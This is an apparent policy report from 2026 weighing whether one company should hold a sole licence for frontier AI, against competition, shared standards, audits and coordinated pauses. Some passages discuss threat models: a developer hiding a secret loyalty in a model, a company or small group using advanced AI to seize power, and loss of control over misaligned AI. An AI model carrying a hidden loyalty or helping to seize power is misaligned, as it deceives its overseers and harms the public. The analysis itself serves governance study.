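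In the example, a firm that could not cover its costs would leave the market. Anthropic is expanding instead, because it is spending now to serve customers it expects to have later, and its revenue had grown 14-fold in a year. The example describes a settled market, so it is a poor guide to a company growing that fast. The accounts therefore don't show that duplicate training is wasteful overall, but the sums are large enough to make the question serious.

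Prices have fallen quickly. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI's o3 cost $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), while its more capable successor, GPT-5, cost $1.25 about eight months later. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. Yet Anthropic said it had made its September cuts "while preserving our margins", and in the first half of the year it kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. It may need such a margin to pay for training, or may have considerable market power. So the price cuts are good evidence of technical progress but weaker evidence of fierce competition.

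Sitaraman and Narechania's argument is stronger for chips and cloud computing. A company that offers a free open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, still needs somebody's computers to run it at scale. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and both, along with Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. A sole licence to develop models would not reduce concentration among these suppliers, but it would end the competition among model developers, which is still substantial.

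### Utility rules as an alternative

Sitaraman and Narechania mostly want to restrain monopolies, using rules that American law has long applied to railways, telephones and other utilities. One such rule, structural separation, keeps the owner of an essential service out of businesses that depend on it. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying goods for companies in which they had a stake, and a similar law could keep cloud companies from building AI models. A milder rule would let them do both but require them to offer every developer the same access and prices. Regulators could also set prices that allow a reasonable return on investment.

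Other rules make it easier to change supplier. Telephone companies had to let departing customers keep their numbers, and a common interface for AI models would similarly let a business switch developers without rewriting its software. The two scholars also suggest a public option, such as a government cloud service that competes with private ones.

Sitaraman and Narechania also list restrictions on entry, which they think might prevent AI developers from repeating the waste seen in railways. Railway companies once built competing tracks at great expense and then cut prices until many of them went bankrupt or merged. This is probably the clearest statement of the commercial case by legal scholars, but it takes up only a sentence or two of a paper mainly about promoting competition. The argument also does not require exclusivity, because a regulator that controls entry can just as easily admit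 several firms.

Goldstein and Salib think that regulating AI's price and quality like a utility's would be a disaster, even if AI were a natural monopoly. They argue that leading experts disagree about which methods will work, so the only way to find out is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. A regulator that set standards for one company would in effect choose the bets in advance.

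In the worked example, with a training cost of 600, a perfectly regulated monopoly produces a surplus of 2,565, against 1,644 from two competitors. But the two competitors would do better if competition cut the cost of each unit from 20 to below about 8 while the monopolist's cost stayed at 20. That is a 60% reduction; by comparison, the price of OpenAI's best model fell by 87.5% in about eight months. A regulated monopolist would surely cut its costs to some extent too, but it would not have to fall very far behind for competition to justify the cost of duplicate training.

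Goldstein and Salib do not want perfect competition either. They rely on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that companies innovate most when they face some competition but can still profit from a new product for a while. The current market, with a few leaders and cheaper followers close behind, may already be near that level of competition, so Goldstein and Salib would leave it alone for now.

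### Whether investors need protection

Frontier AI developers have raised large sums despite each having several strong rivals, which suggests that investors do not insist on protection from competition. In June 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI's owner SpaceX, could each have listed that year at more than $1 trillion, and Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI work, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). SpaceX raised $86 billion that month. OpenAI later postponed its listing until 2027, but Anthropic's could raise as much as $100 billion. Anthropic had already raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

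Investors may become less generous. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, Nolan reports. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. In October, some investors cut their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs*, and shares fell around the world as people began to doubt that spending on AI would pay off soon enough.

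A sole licence would reassure the licensee's investors but leave the country dependent on one company's finances. If one of several competing developers goes bankrupt, the others can buy its chips and hire its staff, but the government would probably have to rescue a sole licensee.

The licence might not even secure the company's income. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* predicts that open models will take over routine coding, drafting and similar work at prices frontier developers cannot match. Those developers would then have to recover their costs from the minority of customers who need the most capable models. To protect a licensee from this competition, the state would have to ban models well below the frontier, which it would have no safety reason to do.

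### Bostrom's publicly traded monopoly

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) provides the most detailed plan for a privately owned licensee. In its single-company version, an American corporation called AGI Corp sells shares worldwide. Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of rival powers, may buy them, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. All shares carry a right to profits, but some carry one vote and others ten or a thousand. The shares with more votes might go to founders or to citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI.

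Cooperating governments would help AGI Corp take a big lead. They could give it subsidies and tax breaks, and pass regulations that impede its competitors, for example by restricting their access to advanced chips. The United States could waive antitrust enforcement so that the company could buy its rivals. Investors would know about these obstacles to competitors, so AGI Corp might be able to raise money cheaply. In an appendix, Bostrom adds that the United States could even give AGI Corp a sole licence.

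Investors might still fear that the government would seize the company once it became valuable. Bostrom therefore wants American leaders to promise not to nationalise it or tax it punitively, ideally in laws and treaties. AGI Corp could also place data centres in several countries to make seizure harder. One proposal would give a group of countries cryptographic keys, and the data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending approval.

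Bostrom's main reason for using a corporation is that property law is familiar and fairly robust, whereas a new international body would take years to set up. Open shareholding would also give rival powers a peaceful way to share in the profits and perhaps less reason to race. He argues that open shareholding would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, he puts the government project at about 0.96 and world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Both figures indicate extreme inequality, so the advantage is modest.

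Bostrom stays neutral between one company and several. With several, governments would not impede competitors or waive antitrust law, and the industry would look much as it does now. If AGI is basically another technology, he expects competition to bring faster progress and benefit consumers more. His argument for one company is that it would be freer to pause, so even in the plan that most resembles a commercial monopoly, the reason for exclusivity is safety.

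The protections for investors also make the monopoly harder to justify commercially. Bostrom notes that competition among several companies would eliminate much of the profit that a single company would keep. A government that had promised not to impose special taxes would struggle to recover that profit for the public, and investors might call a strict price cap expropriation. Investors would still face a large political risk, because the government would keep its power to block unsafe products and even halt development.

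Much of the open shareholding is possible without an exclusive license. Anthropic's prospectus offers shares to the public in the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and parts of Europe. Wide ownership does not guarantee wide control, however, and thezvi points out that a special class of share will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely.

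### A national champion abroad

The commercial case is strongest for exports, because a government may not mind if foreigners pay high prices. If every customer in the worked example were foreign, one national firm would earn 1,600 − F, and two would earn about 1,422 − 2F between them. The country would be better off with one firm, whatever the cost of training.

That result assumes no foreign competitor. If one equally efficient foreign firm enters the market, a single national firm earns about 711 − F. Two national firms earn 800 − 2F between them, because together they take more customers from the foreign firm. A single firm is still the better choice unless F is below about 89, but its advantage is much smaller. That advantage must also exceed the harm the monopoly does to customers at home, which these figures do not include.

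A national champion could also weaken the country. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that a lack of competition may slow the innovation that defence depends on and raise the prices the government pays. If the armed forces relied on a single model, one flaw in it could affect everything from equipment design to automated responses in combat.

The government would also have to pick the right company. In 2017, as Goldstein and Salib observe, Google was the obvious candidate for an AI monopoly. Its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had ample money and computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it anyway. If the United States had licensed only Google that year, it would have shut OpenAI out of frontier development, and nobody could lawfully have founded Anthropic to compete with Google in 2021.

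## The case against concentrating frontier AI in one organisation

Licensing a single developer would end the race between domestic developers but leave one organisation in control of the country's most capable AI. Critics fear that this organisation, or the government behind it, might abuse that power. They also expect the developer to win over its regulator and to innovate less than competing companies would, and they point out that its mistakes would affect everyone who relied on its models.

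*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, gives the fullest account of the danger to the balance of power. Forethought published it in December 2024 and updated it in March 2025. Hadshar and Davidson compare a single project for the United States and its allies with several competing ones, and call their work a rough research note.

### How one project would gather power

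Most obviously, if one project absorbed the chips, staff and customers of all the others, it would be far stronger than any developer is now.

Fewer people would be able to expose a sole licensed developer, because it would have no rivals to publicise its failures. Only people with rare technical skill can tell whether a developer has hidden a dangerous result or built a model that favours its owners. Many of these people would work for the licensee, so they would have to expose their own employer.

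The public would probably get less access to strong AI under a single licensee. Competition pushes companies to sell better models sooner, more widely and at lower prices, and a sole licensee would face little of that pressure. Hadshar and Davidson have in mind systems far more capable than chatbots, which could let people improve their lives on an unprecedented scale. People without such systems would lose a great deal of influence relative to the project that had them.

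Finally, the project would grow closer to the government. Every frontier developer will probably work with the state, but the president and other officials have limited time, so a single project would get all the attention that several would have had to share. It would also gain access to the state's other resources. The government would come to depend on the project in turn, and each would find it harder to restrain the other.

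Defenders of a sole licence reply that the law can build restraints into the project. Hadshar and Davidson agree that good design would help, but they consider rules less robust than competition. A company with rivals sells its best models to avoid losing customers, whereas a licensee would sell them only because a rule required it, and a later government could repeal that rule. They also ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it became very powerful. Constitutions do restrain governments that command armies, but partly because a government needs many people's help to break them, and advanced AI could reduce that need.

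### Seizing power with few accomplices

A traditional coup needs soldiers to move and officials to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse or raise the alarm. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use AI systems internally, warns that highly advanced AI could let a small group do without most of these people. It describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system and gradually use it to gather power for themselves.

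That could happen at a company with many competitors, but a sole licence would make it easier. A company with rivals has to sell systems close to its best to keep its customers, so other people soon have something comparable to defend themselves with. A sole licensee could keep its best system to itself for years.

A sole developer could also more easily hide a loyalty in a model, which would then work normally for almost everyone but serve one person or faction when it mattered. If ministries, banks and the armed forces all relied on that model, that person or faction would have influence inside all of them. With no rival developers, someone else would have to discover the loyalty. If there were three rivals, each with an independent one-in-three chance of discovering it, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (2/3)^3, or about 70%.

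Rivals are an imperfect safeguard because they can usually test only the models a company releases. They would be little help in detecting a hidden loyalty in a model the company used only internally. Independent inspectors with full access would probably do better, and a state could appoint them whether or not it licensed a single developer. The inspectors' job would be harder if the state itself held the licence, because the person best placed to abuse the system might then be the head of the government that employed them.

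### Power without a licence

Defenders of the licence can also reply that power may concentrate whatever the state does. Cotra explains how a private company could overpower states. If AI does most of the work of improving AI, progress could become so fast that a lead of a few months makes an enormous difference. Suppose capability could be measured by a single number. If that number doubled every year, a company three months ahead would be about 19% more capable than its nearest rival. The same lead would make it eight times as capable if the number doubled every month.

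Cotra argues that, at that point, ordinary institutions and other companies' AI might be unable to defend against the leading company's systems. The police and the armed forces would have to rely on that company for protection, even against the company itself. Or the company might keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

If this is right, keeping several developers in business does not guarantee that power stays dispersed. The competition might end with a winner that nobody had chosen or prepared to supervise, and a government might prefer to choose one openly and by law. But a sole licence would remove the nearest rivals immediately, whereas Cotra's scenario depends on a very fast acceleration that might not happen. Cotra also acknowledges that there is no easy solution, because keeping several companies level leaves each less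 time to make its systems safe. The essay instead favours requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with a third party checking both.

Hadshar and Davidson consider the related claim that a single project is inevitable, so the state should design a good one early. They agree that early design would be wise if a monopoly were certain, but they doubt that it is. The rising cost of training should reduce the number of developers, but a second can survive if the market's revenue is more than double the cost of training, since half the revenue would then cover each developer's costs. The threshold is actually slightly higher, because competition also lowers prices. In the worked example in the commercial case, a monopolist earns 1,600 before paying for training and two competitors earn 711 each, so the monopolist's earnings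 must be at least 2.25 times the training cost before a second firm can break even.

Opponents of concentration do not accept that runaway AI progress must leave the leading developer with all the power. They think outside oversight and compulsory sharing could make a decisive lead very unlikely, although the leader would still be hugely powerful. The government could pursue its security interests through defence contracts and partnerships with several companies.

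### How a regulator comes to serve the licensee

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the regulated firm instead of the public, and it can happen without bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who thought that as a rule regulation "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. According to the article, capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Frontier AI already meets these conditions, and a sole licence would leave one company with all of the resources.

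Regulatory capture can begin when companies ask to be regulated. In 2023 Altman asked Congress for an agency to license powerful AI projects, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon took a similar position, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. That year the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that such lobbying could be seen as regulatory capture. They expected licensed companies to gain even more power in policy debates, because those companies could dismiss critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology. Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development has met the same suspicion. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would protect established companies from competition because newcomers could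 not afford to comply.

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported record federal lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Their filings add up to $5.79 million, though a watchdog group put the total at about $7.5 million. Among other subjects, OpenAI lobbied on protection from antitrust law when competitors share information.

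Yet much of the industry's political money goes to opposing regulation. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett's *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025) reported that Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, had raised more than $100 million by late 2025 and was campaigning against state AI laws. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), thinks the companies want both to deter regulation and to win government support for their industry.

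The theory that incumbents want licensing to shut out rivals fits only part of the evidence. Most developers would have good reason to fight a sole licence, because they would lose by it. But once a government had granted one, the companies with the money and motive to lobby against it would have left the frontier, and the licensee would have good reason to defend it.

Staffing is another route to capture, since a regulator needs people who understand frontier models and many of them have worked for frontier developers. The American government's main testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Outside evaluators have ties to developers too. The American Conservative reports that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident,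 is partly funded by a charity whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Such connections are hard to avoid in a small field and do not show that METR's work is biased. They would be even harder to avoid under a sole licence, because almost everyone with recent experience of building frontier systems would have worked for the licensee.

So far, however, politicians have interfered with CAISI more visibly than companies have. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. The next director resigned after three months, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) found that by November the office had no permanent head, had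 stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House. A government that owned or favoured the licensee could use the same control to protect it from inspection.

Even an honest regulator might go easy on the only company it licensed. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) draws on the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to identify the public interest with the companies it relies on. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn found capture there so entrenched that he helped to abolish the board. A regulator could hardly withdraw the only licence if the country had no other supplier, whereas with several licensees it could withdraw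 one licence while the other companies kept operating.

Defenders of a single licence argue that officials can supervise one public organisation more easily than several large private companies. Inspectors would have fewer sites to visit, and no shareholders would press the organisation to keep its methods secret. The argument has some force when inspectors are scarce. CAISI has less than a third of the staff of its British counterpart, so it could examine one developer much more thoroughly than five. But a public licensee might replace commercial secrecy with official secrecy, and its inspectors would need more independence from the White House than CAISI's staff now have.

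### Lost innovation and lost choice

Like Goldstein and Salib, Thierer thinks only experiments by many companies can show which ideas will succeed. A government that chooses which companies and designs to support replaces this process with political judgement, and companies then compete to please officials instead of customers. Thierer would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

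He mainly opposes state ownership, including the partial stakes that the Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* also asks Congress to reject. A sole licence would restrict competition much more than full or partial state ownership.

Thierer also worries about free expression. The Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant, and according to Thierer, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over coverage he disliked. Officials with similar influence over a sole licensee could press it to change how its models answer political questions, and users could not switch to an equally capable rival. This objection is stronger against a sole licence than against ordinary safety rules, which leave users with a choice of developers.

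Frazier (2026) argues in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* that concentration guarantees stagnation. His historical example is Western Union, which bought its rivals and dominated the American telegraph. In 1883 it cost 38 cents to send ten words in the United States and 25 cents to send twenty in England, so Americans paid about three times as much per word. Frazier attributes the difference to greater competition in Europe. But the British telegraph was also a monopoly, because in 1869 Parliament had given the Post Office the exclusive right to carry telegrams. The comparison shows that a private monopoly can serve the public badly, but also suggests that a public one can charge much less.

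His second example, the approval of new medicines, is more troubling for the safety case. Regulators tend to treat new risks more severely than familiar ones, so they may delay a new product that is safer than those already on sale. A sole licensee might similarly stick to training methods its regulator had already accepted, even if an untried method would produce safer systems. Supporters of a project like MAGIC would welcome slower progress in capability but not in safety, and MAGIC's designers conceded that a variety of research groups would probably find safer methods faster.

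Frazier accepts that having many developers may increase the chance of the worst outcomes, such as a loss of control over AI. He would take that risk because he thinks stagnation is certain to cause harm, while new technology only might. That trade is reasonable if the potential harm is a bad product, but much less attractive if it is human extinction, since even a small chance of extinction could outweigh a certain loss of innovation.

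### One developer and one point of failure

If everybody relies on one developer's models, a single flaw can affect everybody at once. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in 2023 that thousands of applications already ran on GPT-3.5, so an attacker who found a weakness in that model could exploit it in all of them.

Ordinary errors would spread in the same way. Suppose a good candidate applies for three jobs, and each employer screens applicants with an AI system that has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the three systems make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three reject her is 0.1%. If the employers use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 10%. The average number of wrongful rejections is the same in both cases, but with a shared model, every employer wrongly rejects the same people.

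A mistake by the government could do similar damage. During the export controls of June 2026, Anthropic's customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. If Anthropic had been the sole licensee, one letter would have cut almost everyone off from frontier AI.

Competing developers have separate staff, computers and legal troubles, which gives some protection against the dangers of relying on one organisation, although their systems may share flaws. A single licensee could also reduce these dangers by maintaining several different models, and it could repair a flaw for all its users at once. But it could match the separation between rival companies only by giving up much of the efficiency that commercial supporters of a monopoly want.

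Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that any policy of restricting who can build AI has a single chokepoint. They say that one discovery that made training much cheaper could break it, leaving a society that had relied on the restriction badly prepared. They had already warned in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI could make matters much worse. They would rather invest in resilience, for example by helping hospitals and power grids fix their software and by screening orders for synthetic biological material, so that attacks do less harm wherever they come from.

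A state could build resilience and also grant a sole licence. Resilience also works better against misuse by people than against an advanced system that its developer cannot control, the danger that most worries supporters of the licence.

### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

Hadshar and Davidson are very uncertain, but their best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate so much power. They expect its benefits to be limited, since governments could regulate the race between Western companies and those companies would sometimes compete to be safer. They also doubt that a merger would do much for security or for America's position against China.

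Opponents of a single project list several ways they might be wrong. Regulation might fail to restrain the race, or only a single project might be able to protect its models from theft. China might respond less strongly to centralisation than they expect. Someone might design a single project with restraints that hold, or a good version of a single project might be politically easier to achieve than good regulation of several. Centralisation might also be inevitable.

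Licensing a single developer could still be the better choice if the danger from AI itself is great enough to outweigh the danger from whoever controls it. Suppose that with several developers there is an 8% chance of losing control of AI and a 2% chance that somebody uses AI to seize power permanently, and that with one developer the chances are 5% and 6%. If the two disasters are equally bad and never happen together, one developer is slightly worse, with a total risk of 11% against 10%. One developer is better if losing control is more than a third worse than a permanent dictatorship. For example, if losing control is twice as bad, counting its probability double gives a weighted risk of 16 for one developer and 18 for several.

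Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its developers did not intend, below 10%. On that estimate, even a project that removed the danger entirely would reduce the risk by less than ten percentage points. Someone who puts the chance at 50% could accept a much larger risk of dictatorship in exchange for reducing it. Different estimates of this chance probably explain much of the disagreement over a sole licence.

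Recent events have weakened Hadshar and Davidson's assumption that regulating several developers is feasible. The White House accord of September 2026 carries no penalties, and the government has sidelined its own testing office. But the same government would have to run or supervise a single project, and Hadshar and Davidson recognise that either arrangement needs a competent state. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of each matters much more than the choice between one project and several.

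## Licensing several developers, or allowing none

A sole licence passes the necessity test only if no less restrictive measure would keep people as safe. In the school example, a no-nuts rule for every seller might make the exclusive contract unnecessary. The equivalent for frontier AI is rules that bind several developers. Those rules would have to deal with three dangers: rivals cut corners, each extra project adds a chance of disaster, and a company that stops alone falls behind. Campaigners for a ban would not license even one developer, because they think nobody should build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people.

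### Standards open to every developer

In June 2026 Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines. He wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any model that failed rigorous tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a law he outlined in November, which would cover only frontier developers. Developers would assess a new model's risks when they began to train it or use it internally, and again before release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with about as much access as an employee.

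A regulator that can block training could make developers advance in steps. Suppose each approval let a developer use up to four times as much computation as its last approved model used. Going from 10^26 operations to 10^28 would then take four approvals, any of which the regulator could refuse. The developer's rivals would face the same reviews, so it would lose less by being careful. Amodei would rather base such decisions on capability than on computation. He proposes that a qualified agency block any model that crosses a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety, but gives no figures for the thresholds.

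He also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human participation. For the first 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decided, a developer could use a much more capable new model for safety work but not to develop its next frontier models. This wait would matter more as AI research got faster. If each model needed 60 days to build its successor, a 90-day wait would cut the number of generations from about six a year to between two and three. If each needed only five days, it would cut the number from 73 a year to fewer than four. A developer might try to avoid the wait by making each model only slightly better than the one before, so the law would have to compare each new model with the last one that had completed its wait.

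Binding standards of this kind limit how far competition can push a developer to cut corners, and they let officials stop every developer at once. But each licensed developer could still cause a disaster on its own.

Licensing also depends on enforcement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that risk reports and audits would restrain a company determined to evade them. He also says that evaluators have not received all the access developers promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A sole licensee would also have intellectual property to protect, so these weaknesses are not a reason to exclude its competitors.

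Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, oppose strict licensing for now because governments are bad at predicting technology and find it hard to undo bad rules. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law regulating home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. Winter and Bullock would first have the government spend heavily on expertise and information, so that it could regulate competently if it had to. Their objection applies even more strongly to a sole licence, because it would be harder for Congress to bring back companies that a monopoly drove out than to amend a testing standard.

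### Supervising the company instead of the model

Any rule for frontier AI has to identify whom it covers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose covering large developers, perhaps identified by their annual spending on AI research, instead of models trained with a certain amount of computation. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers as whole companies because their risky products change quickly.

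Their main evidence against compute thresholds is o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024. A Californian bill that year would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. o1-mini almost certainly used fewer, yet it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Models of its kind improve when given more computing time for each answer, which a training threshold does not count. Training computation is also difficult to count. Legislators would have to decide whether to include the computation used to produce artificial training data or to repeat a failed run. They would also need a rule for a new model that took little computation to train but uses a design discovered by an older model that took a lot.

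Supervising the whole company would also cover dangers that testing a finished model misses, such as sabotage by an employee or the theft of research secrets. It would cover hidden work on unreleased models, where competition gives developers the least reason to be careful. But it would not reduce the number of projects, and a newcomer might build a dangerous system while staying below the spending threshold.

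A sole licence could not easily use the same method, because a ban on everyone except the licensee needs a much more precise boundary. A company wrongly covered by the ban would have to close its frontier work. A rough boundary is tolerable when the law only places companies under supervision, because a company wrongly covered then faces only some unnecessary inspections.

### Private auditors under public authority

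Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* leaves most of the checking to private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. A developer that chose to join would have to show one of these bodies that it met a heightened standard of care, and in return the law would protect it from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. They could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

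With several auditors, one captured or incompetent inspector would do less damage. But the most reckless developer could stay out of the scheme, and an auditor could refuse a certificate but not stop a training run. Auditors that compete for clients also have a reason to be lenient, so Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. The fees can be large, and The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

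The legal protection covers misuse by customers, so it gives a developer little extra reason to guard against losing control of its own model. Amodei rejects this kind of bargain and would keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed every safety rule.

### The pacing debate

A joint slowdown would deal with the race more directly. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. Felstead argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

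Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* sets out a more precise scheme. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They resume only when they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

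The idea gained support within the industry in 2026. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development. OpenAI had said the day before that no single company should decide the pace (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On 28 July, employees of frontier companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Within days, 1,324 people had signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

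In August the Institute for Progress, a think tank, examined the reasoning behind the letter. It found evidence that AI is taking over more AI research, but thought the resulting risks were harder to measure and the word "pacing" was vague. It proposed an if-then rule, under which experts would identify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If developers crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move chips and staff into safety research or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. Progress under this rule could still be much faster than today.

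The institute also warns that automated research could concentrate power in a leading company, whose internal models might move far ahead of anything the public can use. In the companion article *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues reject any new regulatory apparatus likely to concentrate power in a few companies. A sole licence would do that by design. They recommend preparations that would be useful even if the risks proved small, such as more money for CAISI and better ways of verifying what happens inside data centres.

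Verification may be the hardest part of a slowdown. The New Indian Express observes that arms-control treaties could limit missiles because satellites could count them, whereas a data centre training a new model looks from outside like one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference. To enforce a sole licence, a state would also need a way to tell whether anyone else was training a frontier system.

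If every serious competitor joined, an agreed slowdown would reduce the pressure to cut corners and make it easier to stop. Several projects would still exist, but each would have more time to find its mistakes. In September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) urged developers in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* to negotiate such a framework immediately, with outsiders verifying it, because the legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

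### Why antitrust law stands in the way

Companies that agreed to slow AI development might break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of these under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, or "per se". One of these is an agreement between competitors to limit output, and a court might see a joint pause as such an agreement.

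The agreement might be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any transaction. But a company that tested this in court would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

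The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement for a court to condemn. A formal pact among the companies carries the most risk. As a compromise, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Even then, the commitments and penalties that make a pause credible also help prove that the companies have an agreement.

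Discussing safety is much easier to defend. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that companies could properly share technical information about cyber threats. But that policy does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the agencies withdrew their general guidance on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began consulting on a replacement in February 2026.

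Amodei asked in September for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, though he did not name Anthropic. His suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to develop models more slowly could also protect the leading developers' profits.

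Congress could remove most of the antitrust difficulty. An existing statute guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests amending it to allow temporary, reviewable pauses in response to a specific danger. Better still, Congress could order every frontier developer to stop at certain thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. A sole licence would almost certainly need an Act of Congress too, so antitrust law gives legislators no reason to prefer a monopoly to a compulsory slowdown.

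### The argument for allowing nobody

Andrea Miotti's earlier plans gave one international facility an exclusive mandate. Writing in Persuasion in June 2026, Miotti called for an international prohibition on superintelligence. Miotti argues that developers do not understand how their models work inside, and that research on controlling AI is falling further behind AI's capabilities. Even if one scientist found a solution, Miotti says, another company could rush ahead without using it.

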